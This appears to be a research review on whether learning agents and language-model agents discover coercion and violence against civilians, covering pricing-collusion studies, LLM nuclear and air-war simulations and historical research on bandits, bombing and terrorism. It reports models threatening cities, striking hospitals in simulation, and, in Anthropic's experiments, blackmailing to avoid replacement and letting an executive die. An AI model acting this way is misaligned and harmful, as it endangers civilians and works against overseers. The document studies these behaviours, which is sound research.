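In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone took the algorithms to each table entry about twenty times, so they had tried undercutting, but only against a rival that was also still exploring and changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that as exploration faded, the algorithms mostly visited a few familiar prices, which left most of the table out of date or barely trained. They describe the high prices as undisturbed rather than enforced.

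*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes another process, called spontaneous coupling, between algorithms that are short-sighted and do not observe what the other player does. Suppose two of them play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Each starts by rating cooperation at 3 and defection at 5, because when it last tried defecting, the other player cooperated. Both therefore defect and receive 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ at 0, the rating of defection falls below 3 after seven rounds, while the rating of cooperation stays at 3 because neither has used it. Both then go back to cooperating at about the same time.

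An observer would see cooperation give way to mutual harm and then return. This would look like punishment followed by forgiveness, although neither algorithm had reacted to anything the other did. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the effect disappears if the algorithms update their ratings of all actions, including rarely used ones, at the same speed.

Spontaneous coupling does not explain the original pricing results very well. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) points out that Banchio and Mantegazza's algorithms never stop exploring, whereas those of Calvano and colleagues do. Compte adds that algorithms without memory cannot sustain collusion once exploration fades, which fits the small gain Calvano and colleagues found for algorithms without memory.

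*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) examines even simpler learners, which have no representation of an opponent and rate each action by its average reward so far. The outcome again depended on how the learners explored.

| Learners that cannot observe the other player | Exploration | Outcome when two of them meet |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners without memory (Calvano and colleagues) | Random, fading away | Profits only slightly above what the price grid would produce |
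| Q-learners without memory (Banchio and Mantegazza) | Random, continuing at a low rate | Cycles with a lot of cooperation, under some conditions |
| Reward-averaging learners (Douglas and colleagues) | Random, continuing | No cooperation in the long run |
| Reward-averaging learners (Douglas and colleagues) | Random, fading away | Cooperation in some runs |
| Reward-averaging learners (Douglas and colleagues) | Fixed rule with no randomness | Cooperation every time |

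Banchio and Mantegazza's learners behave differently from those of Douglas and colleagues when exploration continues, probably because Banchio and Mantegazza's give more weight to recent rewards. Averaging over all past rewards eventually corrects the mistakes that spontaneous coupling relies on.

Two military agents that trained together might stop shelling each other's villages for similar reasons. Their restraint would look like mutual deterrence, but it could end as soon as one of them tried shelling again and benefited.

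### When self-play produces a real punisher

This does not rule out self-play producing a working threat. Chica and colleagues give conditions under which a Q-learner's final table amounts to a permanent punishment strategy. After both firms have charged the high price, that price must have a higher value in the table than every alternative, and no alternative may have a value above that of charging the high price forever. After any other pair of prices, the competitive price must have the highest value. The threat is also credible if γ is high enough. For the monopoly price in the market described above, the threshold is again about 0.39.

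Chica and colleagues do not prove that learning leads to such a table. The process in which firms never try undercutting does not produce one, because it leaves most of the table at zero. Chica and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bertrand and co-authors on the prisoner's dilemma. It proves that when both players share a single table, self-play learns a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift under certain conditions, including optimistic initial ratings. A player using this strategy responds to a defection by defecting, and returns to cooperation after both have defected.

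More advanced algorithms may also learn to punish. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a newer method that can set any price instead of choosing from a grid. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. This gives some support to the original interpretation, but the audited Q-learners also mostly passed the one-period test and could still be exploited by a longer plan.

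Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, give the clearest example of a learned threat, which they also tested on people. In their market, two firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 customers buy from the cheaper firm if its price is no higher than 4. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per round. Through self-play, a Q-learner learned win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 in the previous round, or if both charged the punishment price of 1. Otherwise it charges 1.

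Undercutting this algorithm does not pay in the long run. A rival that charges 3 earns 180 in that round. The algorithm then charges 1, and the rival must also charge 1 to restore cooperation, which earns it 30. The rival therefore averages 105 over the two rounds, compared with 120 per round from cooperating. Normann and colleagues calculated that, with discounting, the punishment deters undercutting if γ is at least 2/3. This is a real threat because the algorithm responds to an undercut, imposes a loss that outweighs the gain and stops when the rival complies.

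Normann and colleagues then froze the algorithm and offered it to participants in a laboratory market. The 300 participants played five games, with a 95% chance after each round that the game would continue. Some could hand all their pricing over to the algorithm, others could take its advice or override it, and a third group had no algorithm. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, partly because participants repeatedly undercut the algorithm's prices.

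The punishment that had worked on the algorithm's training partners did not deter enough people to keep prices high. Participants may not have recognised the pattern, since people rarely use win-stay, lose-shift themselves. They may also have been willing to accept a single bad round. In either case, the algorithm could not infer why the punishment had failed or adjust its threat, because it had no model of its opponents and was no longer learning.

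### A trained threat against a new government

Calvano and colleagues point out that almost everything a program learns from self-play in a zero-sum board game remains useful against new opponents. Pricing is different because it requires coordination, and each pair of algorithms may learn to coordinate in its own way. The same problem applies to coercion. An agent and a simulated government might learn a pattern in which the government makes a concession after a day of shelling, but a real government that had not trained with the agent would have no reason to follow it.

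The agent could keep learning after deployment, as the re-matched pricing algorithms did. Those algorithms took tens of thousands of periods to adapt to each other. At one decision a day, even ten thousand periods would take about 27 years. An agent that made decisions every few seconds could get through that many in a day, but the government would not react any faster.

Agents might learn threats that carry over to new opponents if they train against many different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that met a wide variety of players learned to work out whom they were facing. Hiding information could also help. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a study by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which collusion carried over to new partners once each algorithm could see only its own last price. Knowing less about its training partner, an algorithm could rely less on that partner's quirks. Larger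 neural networks may also generalise better than tables with 225 situations, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether such networks learn to punish.

A threat that fails to sway a new adversary can still endanger civilians. The frozen pricing algorithms kept their learned behaviour even against opponents it did not influence. An agent that had learned in simulation to shell a village after each refusal could likewise keep shelling, perhaps indefinitely if the real government never conceded.

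## Do language-model agents coerce without being trained to?

An agent that can learn from human examples does not have to discover coercion by chance. A language model starts with many such examples because its developers train it to predict human writing, which includes histories of sieges, accounts of hostage-taking and the work of strategists such as Schelling.

The same writing supplies a version of both conditions for coercion. A history of a siege may put the shelling and the surrender on the same page, even if months separated them, so the model doesn't have to trace a late reward back to its cause. Histories and memoirs also describe what ministers feared and how they reasoned, which gives the model general ideas about adversaries before it meets one. Experiments with language models therefore reveal little about whether a learner could discover coercion without foresight or an opponent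 model. They are more useful for finding out what an agent does when it begins with some of both and nobody has trained it on the conflict. (ShapeLLM's models, by contrast, had trained on the games they played.)

A planning horizon is also harder to define for language-model agents, and the closest equivalent is episode length. Nobody sets a discount factor for how a model should weigh next month's concession in a simulated war. How far ahead the model plans depends on what it writes while reasoning and on any information in its instructions about the time left.

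### A nuclear crisis between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had larger conventional forces. Each turn, both leaders chose simultaneously from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Each option had an escalation score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

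Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next action. In the decision phase, it announced what it intended to do, often with a conditional threat, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning in total.

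The scoring makes the results harder to interpret as coercion. On each turn, the player who chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A player could therefore take territory without the opponent conceding anything. In one game with a limit of 12 turns, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 then chose an option described as targeting major cities and demanding surrender, and it won outright. Claude lost without surrendering, because the rules turned GPT-5.2's greater escalation into territory. This is closer to brute force than to coercion, even though the winning move was a threat.

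### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average escalation without a deadline | Average escalation with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
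| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

The deadline effect came almost entirely from GPT-5.2. With a deadline, its win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and giving a final warning before a strategic strike). GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its open-ended games.

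GPT-5.2 became much more violent when it faced a deadline, even though a deadline shortens the planning horizon and a shorter horizon is supposed to make coercion less attractive. Its reasoning in one game suggests why. On the fifteenth and last turn, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It gained the territory on that same turn, and any retaliation would have come after the game ended, so even an agent that valued only immediate rewards (γ = 0) would have had a reason to strike.

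That strike was not coercive, because the opponent had no decisions left to make, so the result is consistent with the claim that winning slow concessions takes foresight. But it is evidence against the idea that short-sighted agents will be restrained, since GPT-5.2 had apparently held back because its horizon was longer. Payne suspects that this restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, but he had no access to OpenAI's training details.

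The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which seriously weakens the comparison. The open-ended games were about wavering allies and shifts in the balance of power, while two of the scenarios with deadlines involved an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. The instructions for the nuclear scenario included a warning that failing to act first meant "certain destruction", which could make a model escalate with or without a deadline. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the same scenario in which he did not enforce a deadline and GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but those rounds do not appear in his list of the 21 games. A better test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

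GPT-5.2 launched two all-out nuclear attacks, both by accident. Whenever a leader in the simulation chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the action would come out one to three steps higher than the one chosen. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. Because accidents count towards the highest level reached in a game, the median of 900 may somewhat overstate how far GPT-5.2 intended to escalate. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of the scenario about an imminent attack.

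### Threats against cities

Only two of the thirty options, the all-out attack and "Strategic Nuclear Threat", explicitly target cities or their populations. "Strategic Nuclear Threat" targets major cities and demands surrender, so it endangers civilians and states what the enemy must do to spare them. A third option, the final warning, prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance. Most of the other nuclear options have military targets.

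At least one leader chose or accidentally reached these top three levels in 76% of the games. Claude did so in 64% of its games but never went as far as an all-out attack. If we go only by the option's description, models often threatened civilians to win a concession, though nobody had trained them on this game to do so.

The models seldom mention civilians in their reasoning, at least in the passages that Payne quotes. Claude explained one threat as a way to put "maximum pressure" on the enemy to withdraw without using nuclear weapons, but it didn't mention the people in the cities, on whom that pressure depended. Gemini was more explicit when it warned that it would launch against the enemy's "population centers" unless all operations stopped. It issued that warning on the last turn of a game in which each side saw the other's announcements one turn late, so GPT-5.2 could not have responded.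 GPT-5.2 tried to spare civilians even when it escalated, and ordered that a campaign of tactical strikes avoid population centres.

These are selected quotations, and Payne counted references to credibility and commitment but not to civilian suffering. The quotations are therefore good evidence that the models reasoned about putting pressure on an adversary, but weaker evidence that they treated civilian suffering as the source of that pressure.

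Most of the models' 285 conditional threats failed, with the opponent choosing a less aggressive action on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents also de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn. For actual use of nuclear weapons, the study's main text gives a rate of 18% and its appendix gives 14%. The study gives no comparison rate for turns on which nobody had made a threat, so these figures cannot show whether threatening helped a little, made no difference or made matters worse.

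GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often did much less than it had threatened, which may have taught opponents to ignore it. Claude followed through more often, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 29%.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that offered a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating action models took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

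The game's design offers a simpler explanation. A leader who conceded would lose territory to an opponent who did not, and danger to cities had no effect on the score. Because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, the game was close to a zero-sum war, in which no deal can suit both sides. Leaders also read in their instructions that backing down would drive away allies or cause national decline. A government that cared about its citizens and had something to gain from a settlement might concede more readily.

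The simulation provides even less evidence about whether coercion requires an opponent model, because every language model had to assess its opponent and forecast its next move before acting. The models predicted each other fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the escalation scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude was the best forecaster and also threatened cities most often, but three models are too few to establish a connection. To find out whether models would assess and forecast without prompting, or would threaten less if they didn't, someone would have to repeat the games without the first two phases.

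Forecasts also failed at the most important moments. Both rivals wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to stay restrained at the deadline because it had been restrained for so long. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. An opponent model built from past behaviour can be accurate for many turns and then fail when the adversary's incentives change.

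### Choosing a hospital as a target

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied simulated strikes on civilians rather than threats. He adapted a simulation by Rivera and co-authors into an air war among six fictional nations, all played by the same language model. The war began with one nation's surprise attack on another and lasted 14 days. Each day, every nation could take up to three actions from a list of thirty and also send messages. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets: a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

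Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. To compare the harm, he assigned each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the three deadliest comparable attacks he could identify in a database of recent conflicts. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. They are rough, and he recommends using them only for comparison.

| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 1–4 | The same, days 10–14 |
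|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The models chose deadlier targets as the war went on. Averaged over all three models, the expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. Between the same two periods, the share of days on which at least one nation struck a civilian target rose from 2.5% to 25.3%.

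Most of the strikes that endangered civilians seem to have done so incidentally. Dual-use strikes outnumbered civilian ones by five to one for LLaMA-3.1 and by sixteen to one for Gemini-2.5, and the list gives a practical reason for each. For example, destroying a bridge delays troops, and deaths on the bridge don't lengthen the delay. A few strikes are ambiguous, as Schelling's naval blockades were. Cutting off electricity affects nearby bases, but it also makes life harder for civilians, who may then want the war to end.

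The civilian strikes are more puzzling because their descriptions mention no military benefit. Bombing the hospital ends emergency care in the area, and bombing the refugee camp causes "extensive civilian harm". Since harm is the only effect described, it can hardly be a side effect. The model may have chosen these strikes to frighten the enemy government into stopping, or to take revenge. It may also have picked a strong-sounding option from the list without giving the victims any weight. The record of strikes alone may not be enough to distinguish coercion from indifference.

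The agents' stated reasons might have shown whether the models were coercing or indifferent. Drinkall asked each agent for a private explanation of fewer than 30 words every day, but he analysed only the actions and kept the explanations for later research, so his results do not settle the question. The explanations may not have settled it either, because each was so short and had to cover as many as three actions.

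The timing of the strikes is weak evidence against coercion. An agent that bombed a city to win a concession would want to do so while the enemy still had time to concede. The models knew that the simulation would end on day 14, yet they struck civilians most often in the last five days. This fits accumulated retaliation, or a story in which wars grow steadily worse, at least as well as it fits a plan to extract concessions. But an agent trying to coerce can also escalate as earlier measures fail, and some of the late strikes came several days before the end, when the enemy could still concede.

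The test suggested earlier for the village agent would work here too. Researchers could keep news of civilian strikes out of the enemy's daily briefing and see whether the models stop bombing hospitals. Varying the list of options would also help, because half of them were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

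### Blackmailing one person

Blackmail is coercion on a small scale, since it works only if the victim gives in. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments by Lynch and co-authors on "agentic misalignment", in which a model given a job deliberately acts against its employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that the model had access to a fictional company's emails and sometimes resorted to blackmail when its goal conflicted with the company's wishes or when it faced replacement.

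Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to cause this kind of harm. In passages reprinted by *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. It also said it knew of no such case outside experiments at the time.

The blackmailing model needed some idea of what its victim would give in to avoid, but it did not need to look far ahead. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail could prevent something about to happen, and contrasted this with harm meant to prevent a more distant threat. The experiment therefore fits the earlier finding that coercion takes little foresight when the adversary can give in quickly.

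In another of Anthropic's scenarios, which it called highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model often let him die by failing to report the emergency. If the model did this to keep him from replacing it, his death was instrumental, but it was not coercive because he no longer had a decision to make. The same model might therefore blackmail an opponent or remove him, depending on what the situation allowed.

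Later models may behave better, at least on the original tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios with models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to leak confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were hedged instead of clear refusals, mostly under a prompting method the paper was testing. The paper attributes this to long answers reaching the length limit partway through a refusal.

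The paper concludes that a real test will need harder, less widely known scenarios. By 2026 the blackmail story had appeared in many articles and papers, so a newer model could have learned to recognise it. Even if the model refuses in that story, it might not refuse in a military planning system, where the threat is against a town and is written in the language of ordinary operations.

Language-model agents may also coerce less readily than they deceive. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that coercion between such agents was harder to elicit than deception and had weaker effects.

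### Are the models only playing a role?

A model asked to lead a nuclear power in a crisis may write what such a leader would do in a thriller. If so, its threats are poor evidence of how it would behave with real weapons. Details of the nuclear simulation support this objection. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and models playing that leader, even Claude, wrote about exploiting their reputation for unpredictability.

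Wording can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a game between two fictional nations, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in a board game. Launching destroyed the other nation and won the game with no risk of retaliation, so it was brute force rather than coercion.

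In one version, the nuclear power was so far ahead that it would win anyway. With English instructions, GPT-5.2 launched in every run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. Sonnet never launched with Japanese instructions. In a follow-up with Sonnet, Touchent kept the instructions in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, more than double the original 40%, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Because language alone changed the results this much, the rate at which a model threatens or strikes in one simulation is a poor guide to its rate in another.

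Payne replies to a narrower version of the objection, that his models were copying the Cold War. He points out that each model kept its own style while playing both states, that different models behaved very differently under the same instructions, and that copying the Cold War should have produced more caution. These are good reasons to think the historical setting did not dictate the results. But they do not rule out role-playing, because different models could play the same role in different ways.

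It is also hard to judge the models' sincerity from their reasoning. In the nuclear games, each model wrote an assessment before choosing an action and could see it when choosing, so the reasoning could have influenced the choice. Yet throughout whole open-ended games, GPT-5.2 explained that its position was getting worse and still acted with restraint. In the English runs of the board game in which Sonnet was already far ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral language in its reasoning and in 11 of the 17 without. Moral reasoning might have caused the restraint, or the model might have produced both because it had settled into a certain character.

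A model that controls real guns and convincingly plays a ruthless general will shell villagers even if it is only acting. The definition of coercive harm doesn't require intent. An army that used a language model for planning, as several are exploring, would probably give it a role, an enemy and a list of options, as the experiments do. Drinkall told his agents to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, and they still bombed hospitals and cities in the simulation.

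Role-play matters more for predicting what a model will do and for judging how much foresight it needs. The same model may be restrained in one role and brutal in another, so testing it in a few scenarios cannot establish that it is safe. A model can also imitate a far-sighted strategist without working out any consequences itself. It may threaten a city because leaders in its training data do so at that point in a crisis. The 285 threats in the nuclear simulation fit this explanation fairly well, since the models kept making threats that rarely worked in a game that rewarded escalation directly. If some language models come to coerce this way, they draw on the foresight of people who wrote about past wars and may hardly look ahead themselves.

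## What do human wars show about foresight and violence against civilians?

Human wars provide evidence about the incentives for violence against civilians. If armed groups that expect to stay in an area treat civilians better, or if terrorising civilians rarely wins anything, an agent with similar goals in a similar position would have similar reasons for restraint. But wars can't show whether a learning agent could coerce without foresight or some idea of what its enemies fear, because human commanders usually have both. Armies also kill civilians out of revenge, hatred and indiscipline, and researchers can't directly observe an army's discount factor.

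### Bandits who expect to stay

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, distinguished roving bandits from stationary ones. A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, which leaves people little reason to produce. A stationary bandit makes himself ruler and steals regularly through taxes. He gains from keeping order because he takes a share of what his subjects produce. But an autocrat who expects to fall soon gains more by confiscating an asset if it is worth more than the taxes he could still collect on it.

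Suppose a village owns property worth 100, or will pay 20 per step in taxes for as long as the bandit holds it. Let s be his chance of keeping the village from one step to the next. Taxing is better than confiscating if

20/(1 − γs) > 100,

which means γs above 0.8. With γ at 0.99 and s at 0.95, the taxes are worth about 336 and the bandit should leave the property alone. If a rival arrives and s drops to 0.75, the taxes are worth only about 78, and he should take everything. Since γ and s matter only through their product, a patient agent on a contested front line can have the same incentive to plunder as an impatient agent in a secure position. A designer controls only one of the two numbers.

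*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested Olson's idea in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By 2009, bandits there were taxing, administering and protecting remote villages. An international military operation then made regular taxation of these villages permanently impossible, and the same bandits began to seize the villagers' property by force. Observing the same bandits before and after the operation gives stronger evidence than comparing patient and impatient groups, which might differ in many other ways.

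In *Rebelocracy*, the political scientist Ana Arjona applies similar reasoning to civil wars. She argues that armed groups create disorder when they have short time horizons, which usually happens when they are fighting other groups for control of an area. A group that expects to stay has more reason to set up rules and settle disputes. *The Long-Term Economic Legacies of Rebel Rule in Civil War* (Ibáñez, Arjona and colleagues, 2023) found that after the war in Colombia, households that had lived under rebel rule coped better with bad weather. Households fared worse where armed groups had been present but had intervened little or not at all. The paper links the difference partly to the groups' improvements to roads and other infrastructure.

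Jeremy Weinstein, another political scientist, focuses on the time horizons of recruits rather than leaders. He studied four insurgent movements in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, interviewing nearly two hundred combatants and civilians. In his account, rebellions that start with plenty of resources attract people looking for quick material gain. Poor rebellions attract more committed recruits, who are motivated mainly by ideology, police each other's conduct and are less likely to abuse civilians. Fighters may therefore be less patient than their leader.

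Long tenure doesn't guarantee restraint. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as examples of stationary bandits. Both held power for decades while millions of their subjects died. Prosperity may threaten even a ruler who does calculate. In a model by Park (2024), a growing middle class endangers an autocrat's rule, and a far-sighted autocrat ends up with a less developed economy than a short-sighted one.

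Stationary bandits still coerce civilians. Villagers pay an armed group's taxes partly because they fear what it might do to them if they refused. Taxation may involve far less actual violence than plunder, but it depends more on threats. A longer planning horizon can therefore reduce the harm civilians suffer while making an armed group rely more on coercion to support itself.

### States that turn on civilians in long wars

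The opposing evidence comes from wars between states. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) statistically analysed wars from 1816 to 2003 to explain why states target civilians despite legal bans and doubts about whether it works. He found support for two explanations. In long wars of attrition with heavy losses, states become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. They attack civilians so that they can keep fighting with fewer losses, and in the hope that the enemy will give up. States that want to annex territory attack civilians to get rid of people who could threaten their troops now or rebel later.

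Downes gives Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War as an example of desperation. In a later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, he argues that the United States and its allies avoided deliberately targeting civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because they won quickly. Civilians still died in both campaigns. If Downes is right, a military that could plan a long coercive campaign may still cause mainly incidental harm as long as it is winning.

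A long war isn't the same as a long planning horizon, and the researchers mean different things by "long".

| Account | What is long or short | Civilians concerned | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson | How long a ruler expects to keep collecting taxes | His own subjects | The longer he expects to stay, the less he plunders |
| Arjona | How much a group cares about future outcomes compared with present ones | People in areas it holds or contests | Groups with longer horizons create more order |
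| Weinstein | How long recruits will wait for their reward | People among whom the rebels operate | More patient recruits abuse civilians less |
| Downes, on attrition | How long and costly the war has been | Mainly the enemy's population | The longer the war drags on, the likelier a state is to target civilians |

Olson and Downes can both be right because a ruler loses income when his own subjects suffer, but not when the enemy's subjects do. An agent that shells an enemy village to put pressure on its government would have Olson's reason to spare the village only if it expected to govern or tax the village later.

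Even an expectation of staying might not protect civilians. A state that plans to annex a village expects to stay, as a stationary bandit does, but it may see the villagers as future rebels rather than future taxpayers. If it does, looking further ahead gives it a stronger reason to remove them.

Foresight can also contribute to violence in a war of attrition. Suppose a war costs an agent 2 per step and will otherwise go on indefinitely. Shelling the village costs 5 and has a one in ten chance of ending the war at once. The agent gains from shelling if

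0.1 × 2/(1 − γ) > 5,

which requires γ above 0.96, or an effective horizon of 25 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 would never do it. If the war had only ten steps left, no agent would, because the expected saving would be at most 2.

Desperation can also shorten a state's planning horizon. A state that expects to lose within weeks has little reason to worry about later resentment or retaliation, much like the language model that escalated when it faced a deadline. Downes's variables describe the state of the war and the attacker's aims, so they don't show whether desperate leaders were looking unusually far ahead or had stopped looking ahead.

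### Does punishing civilians win concessions?

Even a far-sighted agent has no reason to coerce an opponent by harming civilians if doing so doesn't work. Research on air power suggests that it often doesn't. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) draws on more than thirty air campaigns, including those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, to argue that denial (thwarting an opponent's military strategy) coerces more effectively than punishment (harming its civilians).

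Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tried to cover every attempt at coercion by air power between 1917 and 1999, including threats as well as actual bombing. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their totals as 19 successes (36 per cent) and 34 failures. Their statistical analysis found that coercion was more likely to work when the target was more vulnerable militarily, and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. It found no effect of civilian vulnerability or the target's type of government. With only 53 cases, the study could have missed a modest effect of civilian vulnerability, but it doesn't support the idea that governments are easier to coerce when their civilians are easier to hurt.

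The 36 per cent success rate covers air coercion of all kinds, including attacks on military targets. An agent needs to know how much a threat raises the probability of a concession, which this rate does not measure. If governments would have conceded in 30 per cent of these disputes anyway, the threats raised the probability by only 6 percentage points.

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examines 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together, the groups achieved about three of their 42 policy objectives (7 per cent). Those that attacked civilian targets more often than military ones systematically failed, whatever their objectives. The list covers only groups that were still a concern in 2001 or later, so it may leave out some that had already won and stopped fighting.

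Abrahms's explanation is that people who suffer such attacks conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever the attackers demand, so concessions seem pointless. Schelling warned of this failure, in which the victim sees no connection between giving in and being left alone. An agent could know exactly what a government valued and still fail to coerce it because it had not considered how the government would interpret the attack.

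Fortna (2015) argued in *Do Terrorists Win?* that most studies of terrorism lack a proper comparison, so she compared rebels who used terrorism with rebels who didn't. Her data covered 104 rebel groups in large civil wars since 1989, according to Hot Air's *Does terrorism work?* (2015). She ranked outcomes from total defeat, through wars that died down, to negotiated settlement and outright victory. She concluded that the disadvantages of terrorism generally outweigh its advantages, according to Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015). Inflicting pain through terrorism takes few resources, and the groups that use it are hard to eliminate, but it doesn't help them take or hold territory.

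### Concessions now and defeat later

Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, reached a more troubling conclusion. She thought that data covering whole wars could hide smaller gains, so she collected monthly data on negotiations and concessions in African civil wars. Between 1989 and 2010, governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels who committed more acts of terrorism, and these rebels also tended to gain more concessions, according to her summary reprinted in The Dish's *Terrorism Works* (2014). Science 2.0's *Terrorism works if governments fight back* reports that 45 of 106 groups used terrorism.

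Thomas and Fortna could both be right. Terrorism might bring a government to the negotiating table this month, but the rebels gain little if the talks fail, and the terrorism might still leave them worse off when the war ends.

If so, foresight would discourage this kind of coercion. Suppose an attack brings a quick concession with a net value of 2 but causes a loss of 10 fifty steps later. The agent gains from attacking only if

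10γ⁵⁰ < 2,

which means γ below about 0.968. A more patient agent would refuse. The claim that coercion requires a long horizon assumes that the cost comes first and the concession later. Thomas's and Fortna's findings suggest that the order can be reversed, and a designer who rewarded an agent for each concession, rather than for how the war ended, would be training it on the kind of success that Thomas measured.

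In *Actually, sometimes terrorism does work*, Thomas argues that terrorism gets its power from the war around it, so governments can weaken it by seeking a peaceful settlement. They can also offer concessions to civilians or more moderate armed groups. She doesn't recommend giving terrorists what they want.

### Bombing villages in Vietnam

Attacks on villages within a country at war are easier to compare than whole wars. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) covers more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets from July to December 1969. It places each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, using ratings the US military produced from questionnaires filled in by American officers. Bombing locations come from pilots' reports, and a hamlet counts as bombed if aircraft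 attacked within two kilometres of its centre.

American aircraft bombed insurgent hamlets about ten times as often as government ones, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would show little about the effect of bombing. Kocher and colleagues instead took hamlets with the same rating in July and compared those bombed in September with those that were not. The table shows how many were under moderate or full insurgent control by December.

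| Control in July | Unbombed hamlets under insurgent control in December | Bombed hamlets under insurgent control in December |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate government | 3% | 8% |
| Contested | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate insurgent | 50% | 61% |
| Full insurgent | 84% | 92% |

Among hamlets that began under full insurgent control, 74 per cent of those bombed remained so, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. The difference among contested hamlets was small enough to be due to chance. Only ten hamlets under full government control were bombed, too few for a useful comparison.

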